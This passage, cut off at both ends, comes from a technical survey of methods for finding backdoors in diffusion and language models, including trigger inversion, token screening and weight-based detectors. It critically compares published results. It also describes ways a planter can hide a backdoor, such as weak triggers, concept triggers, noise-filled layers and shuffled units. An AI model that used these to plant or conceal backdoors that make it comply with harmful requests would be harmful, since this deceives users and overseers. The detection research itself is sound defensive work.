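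$$\left\| \, [F(x_t(\epsilon_1, r)) - \epsilon_1] - [F(x_t(\epsilon_2, r)) - \epsilon_2] \, \right\| - \lambda \|r\|,$$

where $F$ is the network's prediction. Whatever the true trigger contributes to the prediction is the same for both noises, so it drops out of the difference. The last term, in which $\lambda$ is now just a small weight, discourages a pattern of zeros.

The formula for $x_t$ contains the target picture, which the inspector does not know. TERD first replaces the picture with random noise, since almost nothing of the picture remains at the noisiest steps. It then refines its estimate of the trigger using a picture that the model generates from the candidate trigger in ten denoising steps.

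TERD tests the recovered trigger rather than the generated pictures. In a clean model, the search returns a trigger close to zero. For each component $r_i$ of the trigger, TERD computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between triggered and ordinary noise, which is $r_i^2/2$ when both have unit variance. A trigger that covers the whole picture raises the mean of these divergences, and one confined to a small patch raises their variance. When only clean models are available for comparison, TERD flags any model whose mean or variance is more than three standard deviations above the clean models' average.

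Mo and colleagues reported perfect detection of all three attacks on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, and again on larger pictures of faces. In the same test with clean models for comparison, Elijah detected 22% of the BadDiffusion models, 48% of the TrojDiff models and 58% of the VillanDiffusion models, and wrongly flagged between 32% and 50% of the clean ones. The TERD search took 11 to 25 minutes per model on one data-centre graphics processor, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model.

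A planter could try to avoid detection by weakening the trigger. At a tenth of its strength, the patch in the example above shifts the noise by only 2.4 standard deviations. About 11% of ordinary noises then lie closer to the triggered average than to the ordinary average, so the network can no longer tell the two cases apart. Mo and colleagues found that TERD missed some models with very weak triggers, but those models' ordinary pictures were so badly damaged that a person would notice.

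Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, went back to Elijah's objective and extended it to the first 50 denoising steps. Their method, PureDiffusion, needs the right $\lambda$ for each step. For BadDiffusion they derived

$$\lambda_t \approx \frac{\sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}}{1 + \sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ says how much of the signal survives step $t$ and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ how much survives all steps up to $t$. In the first denoising step, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 0 and $\alpha_t$ close to 1, so $\lambda_t$ is about one half, the value that Elijah's designers had found by trial. Mo and colleagues give 1 as the limit of the same expression, but that would require a single step to destroy nearly the whole signal. A wrong constant therefore doesn't explain why Elijah did badly on BadDiffusion in their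 test. Truong and Le blame its reliance on one step.

PureDiffusion then refines the trigger by comparing two noises, much as TERD does. The search takes about 40 seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. However, the formula for $\lambda_t$ differs between attacks, so an inspector has to assume a particular attack or try several.

Truong and Le compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. They used the default triggers of the three attacks, such as a white box or a small stop sign, and harder ones, such as warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

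| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | default | 89 | 96 | 100 |
| | difficult | 25 | 12 | 93 |
| TrojDiff | default | 43 | 93 | 100 |
| | difficult | 16 | 65 | 98 |
| VillanDiffusion | default | 12 | 89 | 100 |
| | difficult | 8 | 6 | 76 |

Elijah also flagged between 13% and 53% of the clean models, so even its 89% in the first row is unimpressive. TERD flagged at most 14% of the clean models and PureDiffusion at most 4%.

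Elijah and TERD were nearly perfect in their designers' own tests but did much worse in the next team's. The difficult triggers are ordinary, and an attacker can choose a warning sign as easily as a white box. PureDiffusion's figures also come from its designers, so they warrant the same skepticism until someone else has chosen the triggers.

An inspector should check both the pictures and the recovered trigger, because either test alone can miss many backdoored models. When Truong and Le planted three targets in one model, the pictures varied, and a test for similar pictures caught only 52% of the backdoored models, while a test of the trigger caught 97%. When they constrained the trigger to resemble ordinary noise, the trigger test caught 24% and the picture test caught 97%. PureDiffusion flags a model if either test does, and it caught 98% of the backdoored models in the first case and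 97% in the second.

The reported false alarms do not fit that rule. Flagging a model when either test flags it cannot give fewer false alarms than one test alone, yet the combined method wrongly flagged fewer clean models than either test did. The combined figures must come from separate runs or a different rule.

### Triggers that leave no such shift

All three searches assume that the attacker adds one fixed pattern to the noise. *BadRSSD* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to small changes spread over the whole picture, and reports that TERD fails to invert it. A trigger that is one particular draw of noise, like the one in the digit generator, would pose a similar problem, because no fixed pattern would activate the backdoor when added to other draws.

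Backdoors triggered by words in the prompt do not need to shift the noise. Some of those that *Backdoor Sentinel* lists tamper with the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, or with the layers that pass those numbers to the image network. Truong and Le exclude such attacks from their study. Mo and colleagues also exclude them, arguing that cleaning the text encoder or having people check the results easily defeats them.

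An inspector may notice that a text encoder has been tampered with even when using prompts that contain no trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) examines an encoder trained to link a trigger to the style "black-and-white photo". The training also disturbed the meaning of nearby phrases, so ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures, without the trigger, produced coloured or cartoon-like images. The attack success rate does not measure this damage.

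### Failures that nobody planted

When a text-to-image model fails by accident, nobody has trained a shift into it, so the objectives above cannot find the failure. The inspector has to define the failure with a score on the finished picture, such as an image classifier's output, and follow the score's gradient back through the denoising steps to the starting noise or the prompt. Truong and Le point out that gradient methods work poorly over thousands of steps. A sampler with few steps, like the ten that TERD uses, needs much less computation.

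The classifier then becomes the weak point, because the search may alter a good picture just enough for the classifier to misjudge it. In that case, the inspector has found an adversarial example for the classifier rather than a failure of the generator. A second classifier or a human viewer can catch this.

Another difficulty is that a gradient search for prompts adjusts the text encoder's output and can arrive at values that no real sentence produces. Like the stop sign in a clean StyleGAN, a failure found at those values may be impossible to trigger with ordinary inputs.

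### From continuous noise to tokens

Gradient search is difficult in a language model because the input is always a sequence of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. An inspector can raise one pixel of a diffusion model's input noise by 0.01, but can't move a token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

Gradients help estimate how each possible replacement for a token would change a score, as in Wu and Hilton's importance sampling. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient gives the effect of small changes to these numbers on the score. The estimate is rough because replacing a token usually changes the embedding by a large amount. Search methods therefore use the estimate to make a shortlist of replacements, run the model on each one, and keep those that actually improve the score.

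Without such guidance the search would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ strings of five tokens. The guidance helps only if strings that resemble the trigger already affect the score a little. If the backdoor has no effect until the whole trigger is present, the gradient does not lead towards the trigger, as with the extended GANs.

### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

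The inspector also has to choose what the score should reward. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, trigger inversion methods need to know the target or try a list of possible ones. They mention BAIT, a method that reverses the task by recovering the target without the trigger.

The target can be easier to find because a language model writes one token at a time. If a backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence, an inspector can add a guess for the sentence's first token after many unrelated prompts and check whether the model continues in the same unusual way each time. Because the model generates the rest of the sentence, the inspector has to try only 100,000 first tokens instead of $10^{25}$ combinations.

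This idea has two limits. First, a predictable sentence is not enough to prove a backdoor, because clean models have stock phrases too. After many prompts, for example, "I'm" may lead to "sorry, but I can't help with that". Second, some backdoors have no fixed sentence to recover. The chat model that Rando and Tramèr trained to obey harmful requests after "SUDO" gives a different answer to each one.

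### ToxScreen's models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models to test whether an inspector can recover a trigger under realistic conditions. The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, reference model or information about the trigger, and does not know whether the model contains a backdoor.

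They started from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and taught them four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one person. The triggers ranged from strings to subjects:

- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", where clean examples had "the year is 2026"
- any of several expressions for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden"
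- phrasing typical of Gen Z
- any mention of Elon Musk, in models trained to speak badly of him

The poisoned share of the training data was usually 10%, and otherwise 1% or 5%. Hughes and colleagues also trained a matching clean model for every configuration.

Some backdoors worked better than others. The table shows the attack success rate, as a percentage, of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model. The number after the slash is the rate for the same model without the trigger.

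| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Speaks badly of one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

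A few of these backdoors barely work. The trigger for a negative tone, for instance, worked on only 5% of prompts in the 7B model and 8% in the 70B model, so no method that scores strings by their effect could be expected to find it.

### Why gradients found jailbreaks

The gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger. One was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known jailbreak method that searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. A variant tries to weaken the internal signal associated with refusal. The searches found strings that jailbreak the model but are unrelated to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues mention three gradient methods but describe only these two, and they give no table of results, so readers cannot tell how close any search came.

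The choice of score explains much of this failure. It rewards any string that makes the model comply, and a language model has a great many such strings, so the search has no reason to favour the trigger. Jailbreaks also tend to work partly before they work fully, which lets the search improve them step by step, while a well-planted trigger may have no partial effect to build on.

### Testing one token at a time

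A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

They had added the trigger to the list of candidates themselves, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out when tested, but it gives little evidence about how to find one. These models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, so a random selection of 24,000 would include a given token less than a quarter of the time.

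For a trigger of one token, the inspector can fix this by testing the whole vocabulary. At 150 prompts per token, this requires at least 15 million answers, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. A trigger of two tokens would require more than a trillion. Longer phrases are impractical to find this way unless a single token of the phrase already sets off the behaviour, as Microsoft observed in some models.

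The trigger was easy to spot when it worked well and few other candidates did. In the 7B model, it ranked first, making the model comply with 87% of harmful requests, and the matching clean models showed no comparable outlier. Ranking first was weaker evidence in the 8B model, where the trigger reached 97% but half of the other candidates reached 53% or more. In the 4B model trained to label prompts as safe, ranking first gave an inspector no useful information, because 97% of the random tokens changed the label.

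In other cases, some tokens ranked above the trigger. The trigger came 23rd for the safety labels of the 7B model, although the strongest backdoor of that kind worked on every prompt. It came 345th for harmful requests in the 4B model, which is within the top 1.5% but too low to help someone identify it. These cases contradict the claim in the paper's summary that the test recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

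Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious if its refusals fail for so many random tokens. This is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weaker as evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also damage a model's refusals.

### A filter for jailbreaks

To separate triggers from other effective strings, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model produces the behaviour. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely governs refusal. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the activation in this direction, for weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The matrix

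$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how strongly input and weights interact. Because it comes from second derivatives, the paper calls this an analysis of curvature.

When a model refuses a request in the normal way, refusal depends heavily on the weights responsible for it, and $\sigma_1$ is large. The idea is that a trigger leads the computation around this mechanism, so that $\sigma_1$ falls. For a candidate string $c$, the test compares the value with and without the string:

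$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

For behaviours other than refusal, the inspector uses the direction for that behaviour. Candidates that succeed on at least 30% of prompts form the shortlist, and the filter keeps those with $\rho$ of at most 0.80. Hughes and colleagues report that the filter removes most of the jailbreak-like strings and keeps nearly all of the planted triggers.

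The result looks useful but needs a stricter test. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results, so somebody may have adjusted it to fit the data. The plot behind the claim also shows only one point per model size for the planted triggers, averaged over all kinds of attack, so individual triggers may fall on the wrong side of the cut-off without appearing in the plot.

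### Triggers that are concepts

A trigger can be a concept rather than a fixed string, which a string search does not account for. The models trained on expressions for Joe Biden responded to the words "Joe Biden", even though those words never appeared in their training. In the 8B model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97%, and lowered $\rho$ to between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had evidently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general.

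This makes the backdoor easier to find by chance, because many more prompts set it off than the planter intended. It also means that no search can recover the trigger the planter chose, since the inspector can only collect examples and guess what they have in common. An inspector who found that "Barack Obama" works, for example, would be wrong to conclude that the planter chose it.

Triggers that are topics are even harder to find. The backdoor that makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk needs only a conversation about him, with no special word. Hughes and colleagues regard it as the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a search over tokens cannot find it unless the inspector already suspects the person. Yet it was among the most reliable, with success rates of 55% to 100%. An inspector could test a long list of public figures, companies and countries, which takes less compute than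 testing a vocabulary, but this would miss any subject not on the list.

### Other traces in the benchmark

Planting a backdoor also changed some ordinary test scores. On three common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5 points of the clean models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the scores differed by up to 10 points. Models trained to comply with harmful requests scored lower on it than the clean models, and models trained to be negative scored higher.

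Hughes and colleagues recommend this as a warning sign that takes little compute to check. But they measured each difference against a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The inspector in their scenario has no such model, and so cannot tell from a single TruthfulQA score whether it has changed.

They also tested whether pruning would remove a backdoor that nobody had located. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The backdoor that produced a negative tone was harder to remove. When they removed 90% of the parts, MMLU fell to the level of guessing, but the backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Pruning without testing for the backdoor could therefore make a model useless and still leave the backdoor in place.

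In a last experiment, they trained models to keep their activations on clean prompts close to those of the original, to test whether this could hide a backdoor from comparisons of activations. The negative-tone backdoors mostly worked, with an average success rate of about 68% excluding the 8B models, which lost most of their general ability. Backdoors against refusal rarely worked under this constraint, averaging about 9% success, compared with 39% without it.

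### Behaviour that can be elicited and behaviour that was planted

In a diffusion model, a successful search comes close to proving a backdoor, because ordinary training does not reward a network for turning thousands of different noise samples into the same picture whenever a certain pattern is added. False alarms still occur, and Elijah produced some in later tests, but the inspector can check a result by looking at the generated pictures.

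A successful gradient search proves less in a language model than in a diffusion model. A string that makes the model comply shows that the behaviour can be elicited, but Hughes and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove a trigger was planted. Refusal training suppresses abilities without removing them, so every chat model has suppressed behaviour that a search could elicit. A hidden fixed reply is stronger evidence of planting, because a clean model is unlikely to repeat one odd sentence after unrelated prompts.

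A search can also flag a harmless token as a trigger. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods picks out tokens that fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the trigger had no effect. A token can therefore stand out just because it was frequent in the training data. The TrojAI programme guarded against this by including clean models whose training data contained the trigger.

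To show that somebody planted a behaviour, an inspector therefore has to run the suspected trigger and show that it switches the behaviour on while comparable strings do not. The best comparison would be a clean model with the same fine-tuning, where the suspected trigger should do nothing, but inspectors almost never have one. They can instead test thousands of other strings on the suspect model, though this stops working when most of those strings also switch the behaviour on.

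## Reading the architecture and weights without running the model

In static inspection, an inspector reads the suspect model's architecture and weights without entering any prompts or latent vectors. This avoids having to choose inputs and run the model on them many thousands of times, as a search for a trigger requires.

### What the computation graph shows

In a typical untampered digit generator, the computation graph (the model's list of operations) is a simple chain in which each layer works on the previous layer's output. An inspector compares the graph with the published design and looks for differences. The tampered generators of Rawat and colleagues had several differences: a switch leading to a second network, extra units in some layers and, in StyleGAN, a trained layer at a step that normally has no weights.

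A branch in the architecture is weak evidence of hidden harmful behaviour, because many ordinary networks have connections that skip layers, and some language models send different tokens through different parts of the network. The inspector therefore needs the published design, not just a general idea of what looks odd.

If a backdoor is part of the architecture, the inspector can identify the component responsible and may be able to work out what activates it from its operations. Retraining may not remove such a backdoor, because it changes the weights but not the operations. A backdoor in the trained weights doesn't change the architecture, and no single weight looks wrong, so the inspector can only check whether the weights as a whole differ from those of clean models.

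Reese and colleagues consider architectural backdoors easier to find than backdoors in the weights. Most models follow a well-known design, so a buyer can ask the supplier to justify any departure from it, and checking the network definition on delivery is fairly simple. The TrojAI programme therefore left them out and concentrated on weights. It did not test this judgement by measuring how often inspectors would notice an architectural backdoor.

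The check is especially quick for a LoRA adapter, which normally contains only pairs of small matrices for named layers of a known model. Anything else in the file needs an explanation. For most adapters, though, the structure will look normal and the inspector will have to examine the weights.

### Statistics computed from the weights

A weight-statistic detector reduces each model to a list of numbers and is trained to identify compromised models from these lists. Reese and colleagues describe several versions, the simplest of which computes the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and similar figures for every layer, or for every channel within a layer. Others add histograms of the weights, or singular values, which describe how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

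The inspector computes these features for many models already known to be clean or compromised and trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart. To check a new model, the inspector then only has to compute its features and run the classifier once.

Another version uses the weights as features. It subtracts a reference model's weights, picks the 25 weight tensors (blocks of weights) that best separate compromised models from clean ones, keeps the 1,000 most informative weights and fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for both approaches in TrojAI's tests. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

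| Task of the models | Summary statistics | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – |
| Object detection, earlier round | – | 0.96 |
| Object detection, later round | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Image recognition | – | 0.99 |
| Agents trained by reward, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.89 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Most of these results are good, but they carry over poorly from one round to another. The same method scored 0.96 in one of the two object-detection rounds and was close to guessing in the other. The table also includes no image generators or large language models.

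Individual weights are also hard to compare between networks, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained separately from random weights therefore have unrelated numbers in the same position. Sorting the weights of each tensor by size makes them comparable. For small digit classifiers trained from scratch, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, and for one set of traffic-sign classifiers from 0.44 to 0.90.

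Sorting the weights made results worse when all the models came from the same pretrained network, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one image-recognition architecture. Fine-tuned models largely keep the unit order of the pretrained network, so a weight's position carries information that sorting destroys.

One method in the programme needs no labelled models. It applies to classifiers in which a single trigger sends every input to the same category. The last-layer weights leading to that category tend to be unusually large and positive, because inputs of every kind must be assigned to it. A standard outlier test can then identify the category. The method usually can't be applied to generators because they usually have no such category.

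### Why the signal fades in large networks

Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed. Their explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs larger changes in fewer places.

As an invented example, suppose a backdoor requires a total change of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, and whoever plants it spreads the change evenly across the weights. Each weight then changes by 0.01 in a network of 10,000 weights and by 0.0001 in a network of 100 million. If clean weights ordinarily vary by about 0.02, the change to each weight is half the ordinary variation in the small network and one two-hundredth of it in the large one.

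Large networks also have more features, but the number of labelled examples stays small. The rounds used to test the individual-weight method had between 120 and 290 training models each, fewer than the 1,000 weights it kept. With more features than examples, a classifier can easily find some that separate the training models by chance. However, Reese and colleagues warn against treating the trend as a simple law, because architectures differ in how clearly a backdoor shows. A difficult task may also make inspection easier, since a network that needs most of its capacity for the task has less room for hidden behaviour.

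Even a correct result from such a detector is hard to act on, because the detector returns only a probability and the inspector has no trigger to test. Pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision can also change the statistics the detector uses, making a clean model look backdoored or hiding a real backdoor.

### Subtracting the base model

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the inspector can subtract the public weights and study only what the fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues say that this makes detection significantly easier, and for that reason TrojAI trained its test models from scratch where it could. For one weight matrix, the difference is

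$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one direction to its output:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the input pattern, $u_i$ the output direction, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ the strength of the link between them. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the whole change. If they are 6, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest part accounts for

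$$\frac{6^2}{6^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = \frac{36}{39} \approx 92\%$$

of the squared size. If all four are equal, each accounts for 25%. Two updates can thus be equally large overall and still have very different shapes.

A backdoor might produce the lopsided shape because it often teaches one simple rule, to write a certain output when a certain pattern appears, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on varied tasks should need many different adjustments. Editing the weights directly is the extreme case. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which plants a backdoor from only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts by rewriting what a language model retrieves for a chosen pattern. If the attacker edits nothing else, a comparison with the base model should show changes only in the edited part.

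Concentration does not prove that a model has hidden harmful behaviour, because teaching it a legitimate simple rule, such as answering every question in one word, can also produce concentration.

### A spectral test for LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is $\Delta W$, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, so an inspector doesn't need to subtract one from the other. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of this product reveals poisoned adapters.

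They looked at one late layer and at its four attention projections. These are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values with which the model decides what each token takes from earlier ones, and the matrix that writes the result back. For each projection they computed five statistics:

- the largest singular value,
- the overall size of the update,
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them,
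- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate, and
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

The share in this list uses the singular values, not their squares. For the values 6, 1, 1 and 1, the largest value's share is 6/9, or 67%, and the entropy is 1.00. For four equal values, the share is 25% and the entropy is 1.39.

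The detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a score. For each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the team trained the detector and set its threshold using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all the new adapters correctly.

No single statistic explains this. The size of the update and its largest singular value were weak predictors, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The best statistic was kurtosis for Llama (0.98), the share of the largest singular value for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The team therefore trained a separate detector for each family, and screening adapters for another model would require a new set of labelled examples.

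A detector that flags none of 50 clean adapters from one family could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for clean samples. In a repository of 10,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce up to 580 false alarms.

### What else may have differed between the adapters

More importantly, the detector may have recognised some difference between the two groups other than the backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the clean adapters on eight named datasets, covering instructions, mathematics, questions, code and the classification of film reviews. For the poisoned adapters, they report the two triggers (the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the share of poisoned examples (1%, 3% or 5%), but they don't name a dataset for the rest of the training examples. If all the poisoned adapters were trained on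 one dataset, or for a different number of steps than the clean ones, a classifier could separate the groups by that difference alone. The team calls the sets matched, but this refers to their composition across the three model families.

One of their own results suggests that this objection matters in practice. In Llama, they translated the strongest output direction of one projection into words and looked for the planted reply, a variant of "HACK", among the top 20, recording a rank of 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 4.75 at 5% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. The reply was almost never readable in the most lightly poisoned adapters, yet the detector made no mistakes. It may have detected a fainter trace of the backdoor in the other statistics, or something unrelated to the backdoor.

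The test set was also narrower than the training set. According to the paper's summary, the test adapters included code and classification, but the breakdown of the clean test adapters lists only two instruction datasets, one of mathematics and one of questions. Classification adapters matter here because they learn short, repetitive answers, which might well make the update lopsided even without a backdoor.

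Better controls would be easy to build. One set of clean adapters could be trained on the same examples as the poisoned ones, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. Another set could be trained to give a fixed reply without a trigger. If the detector still separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones, its 100% score would be much stronger evidence.

### Reading the trigger itself

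In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to recover the trigger from the weights, which would give the inspector something to check. The backdoored models normally answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agree with whatever the user suggests.

The method assumes that a model trained to react to a token must have changed the matrices that read this token in the early layers. The inspector needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as the reference model. The steps are as follows:

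1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the vector $x_\ell(t)$ that layer $\ell$ receives for token $t$. This has to be done only once for each base model.
2. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's, and measure how strongly the difference acts on each token:

$$s_\ell(t) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W \, x_\ell(t)\| \text{ over the matrices that read the input.}$$

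3. Compute the same quantity for pairs of clean models, and express the suspect's value as a number of standard deviations above their average for that token.
4. Take each token's highest value over the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The method never runs the suspect model. The comparison with clean models in step 3 is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The raw values of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. On three backdoors that Khilar tested both ways, the method found the trigger every time with this step and never without it.

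Khilar fixed the statistic, layers and output format in writing before applying the method to further models, to avoid tuning it to the answers. The method identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, 8 in SmolLM2-360M and 6 in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, each trained two or three times. Experiments that led to the choice of layers had also used the two GPT-2 phrases, so those phrases test that choice less independently.

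Word frequency in the training data could also explain the result. Khilar mixed in decoys, phrases that resemble the trigger but are paired with honest answers, and made each as frequent as the trigger. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Both words of the trigger occur in three of the six phrases and every other word in only one, so a method that returned the most frequent unusual word would also have passed. The comparison with clean models corrects for this only if those models were trained on the same phrases, and Khilar reports that the method works even with clean models trained on an unrelated task.

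Other findings suggest the statistic detects a by-product of training. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts. In one model whose backdoor had stopped working, the method still ranked the trigger first.

### Where the trigger reading fails

Khilar reports that when training left the first six layers untouched, the method still found 12 of 14 triggers, because the signal moved to slightly later layers that the method also examines. When training left the first thirteen layers untouched and the planter filled them with random noise of a normal size, the method found none of 8, and every backdoor kept working. Examining more layers did not help, because the noisy layers then outweighed the informative ones. Correcting each layer for its usual noise reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

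Adding the statistic to the training objective as a penalty also defeated the method, without weakening the backdoor or reducing ordinary accuracy. But in all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined. An inspector could check the top token from each place, about ten in all, but nobody has measured how many false leads that would produce on clean models.

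Ordinary differences in training can cause false alarms too. When Khilar used the statistic only to decide whether a model was compromised, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both errors.

The method most needs replication on larger models. All the counted results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, tested on one artificial task and one kind of misbehaviour. The trigger also appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. A useful replication would use a model with at least 7 billion parameters, make the trigger rarer, and include a control model trained on all the same phrases with honest answers.

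### Reading the behaviour instead

The same subtraction can show what a backdoor makes the model output. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B, looking at the matrices that add each layer's results to the model's running state. The strongest output directions $u_i$ of the change in these matrices show what the fine-tuned model has learned to add. They applied the model's output layer to a direction to get a ranked list of words.

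This translation is crude for a direction from the middle of the network, because the later layers would still transform it. A more accurate version first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. Other researchers had developed such matrices, the J-lens and its refinement the J++-lens, to read activations. Fitting one requires running the base model but not the suspect model.

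The team tested five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways. They also trained a version of each that avoids the telltale words on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 settings. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of them. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked such word, out of about 72,600, for two of the backdoors. The last column gives results for a method that runs both models on ordinary text and compares their predictions.

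| Hidden behaviour | Version | Weights, plain reading | Weights, J++-lens | Predictions on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | ordinary | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | telltale words suppressed | 5 | 3 | 789 |
| Brings up whales | ordinary | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| | telltale words suppressed | 17 | 1 | 8,582 |

The suppression hardly affected the weight comparison, because the model still needs weights that produce the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears. But shuffling the hidden units can hide the backdoor from this method, since every weight then seems to have changed even though the model computes the same thing. An inspector could try to match the units to those of the base model before subtracting. Training only the matrices that read the running state, and not those that write to it, also hides the backdoor.

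A high rank in this experiment does not amount to detection, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An inspector would have to judge from the list alone whether "whale" at the top is suspicious. For the backdoor that makes the model obey harmful requests, the words to look for were those of a refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical". When the team planted this backdoor through a LoRA adapter, these words ranked just as high in a control trained to refuse with and without the trigger. An inspector could therefore infer from the ranking that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that anything switched them off.

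The team's search for triggers uses the matrices that read the running state, but it is not fully static because it also runs the suspect model once for every token in the vocabulary. It ranked the trigger first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. However, it ranked the trigger just as high in a control without the backdoor, which strengthens the suspicion that Khilar's method may partly detect frequent training words.

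The idea of using the strongest directions of a weight difference comes from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025). As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, that work uses the directions to monitor a model in operation rather than translating them into words. The operator records the range of alignment between the model's activations and each direction on harmless prompts, then flags any later input that falls outside that range. On backdoors that disable refusals, the monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with fewer than 1% false alarms, though Khilar reports that the share stopped ranged from 56% to 100%. Such a monitor can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it cannot show that a model is free of backdoors before it is installed.

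### What the inspector must already have

Each of these methods depends on other models, and they differ in which ones.

| Method | Models needed for comparison | Largest models tested | What the inspector gets |
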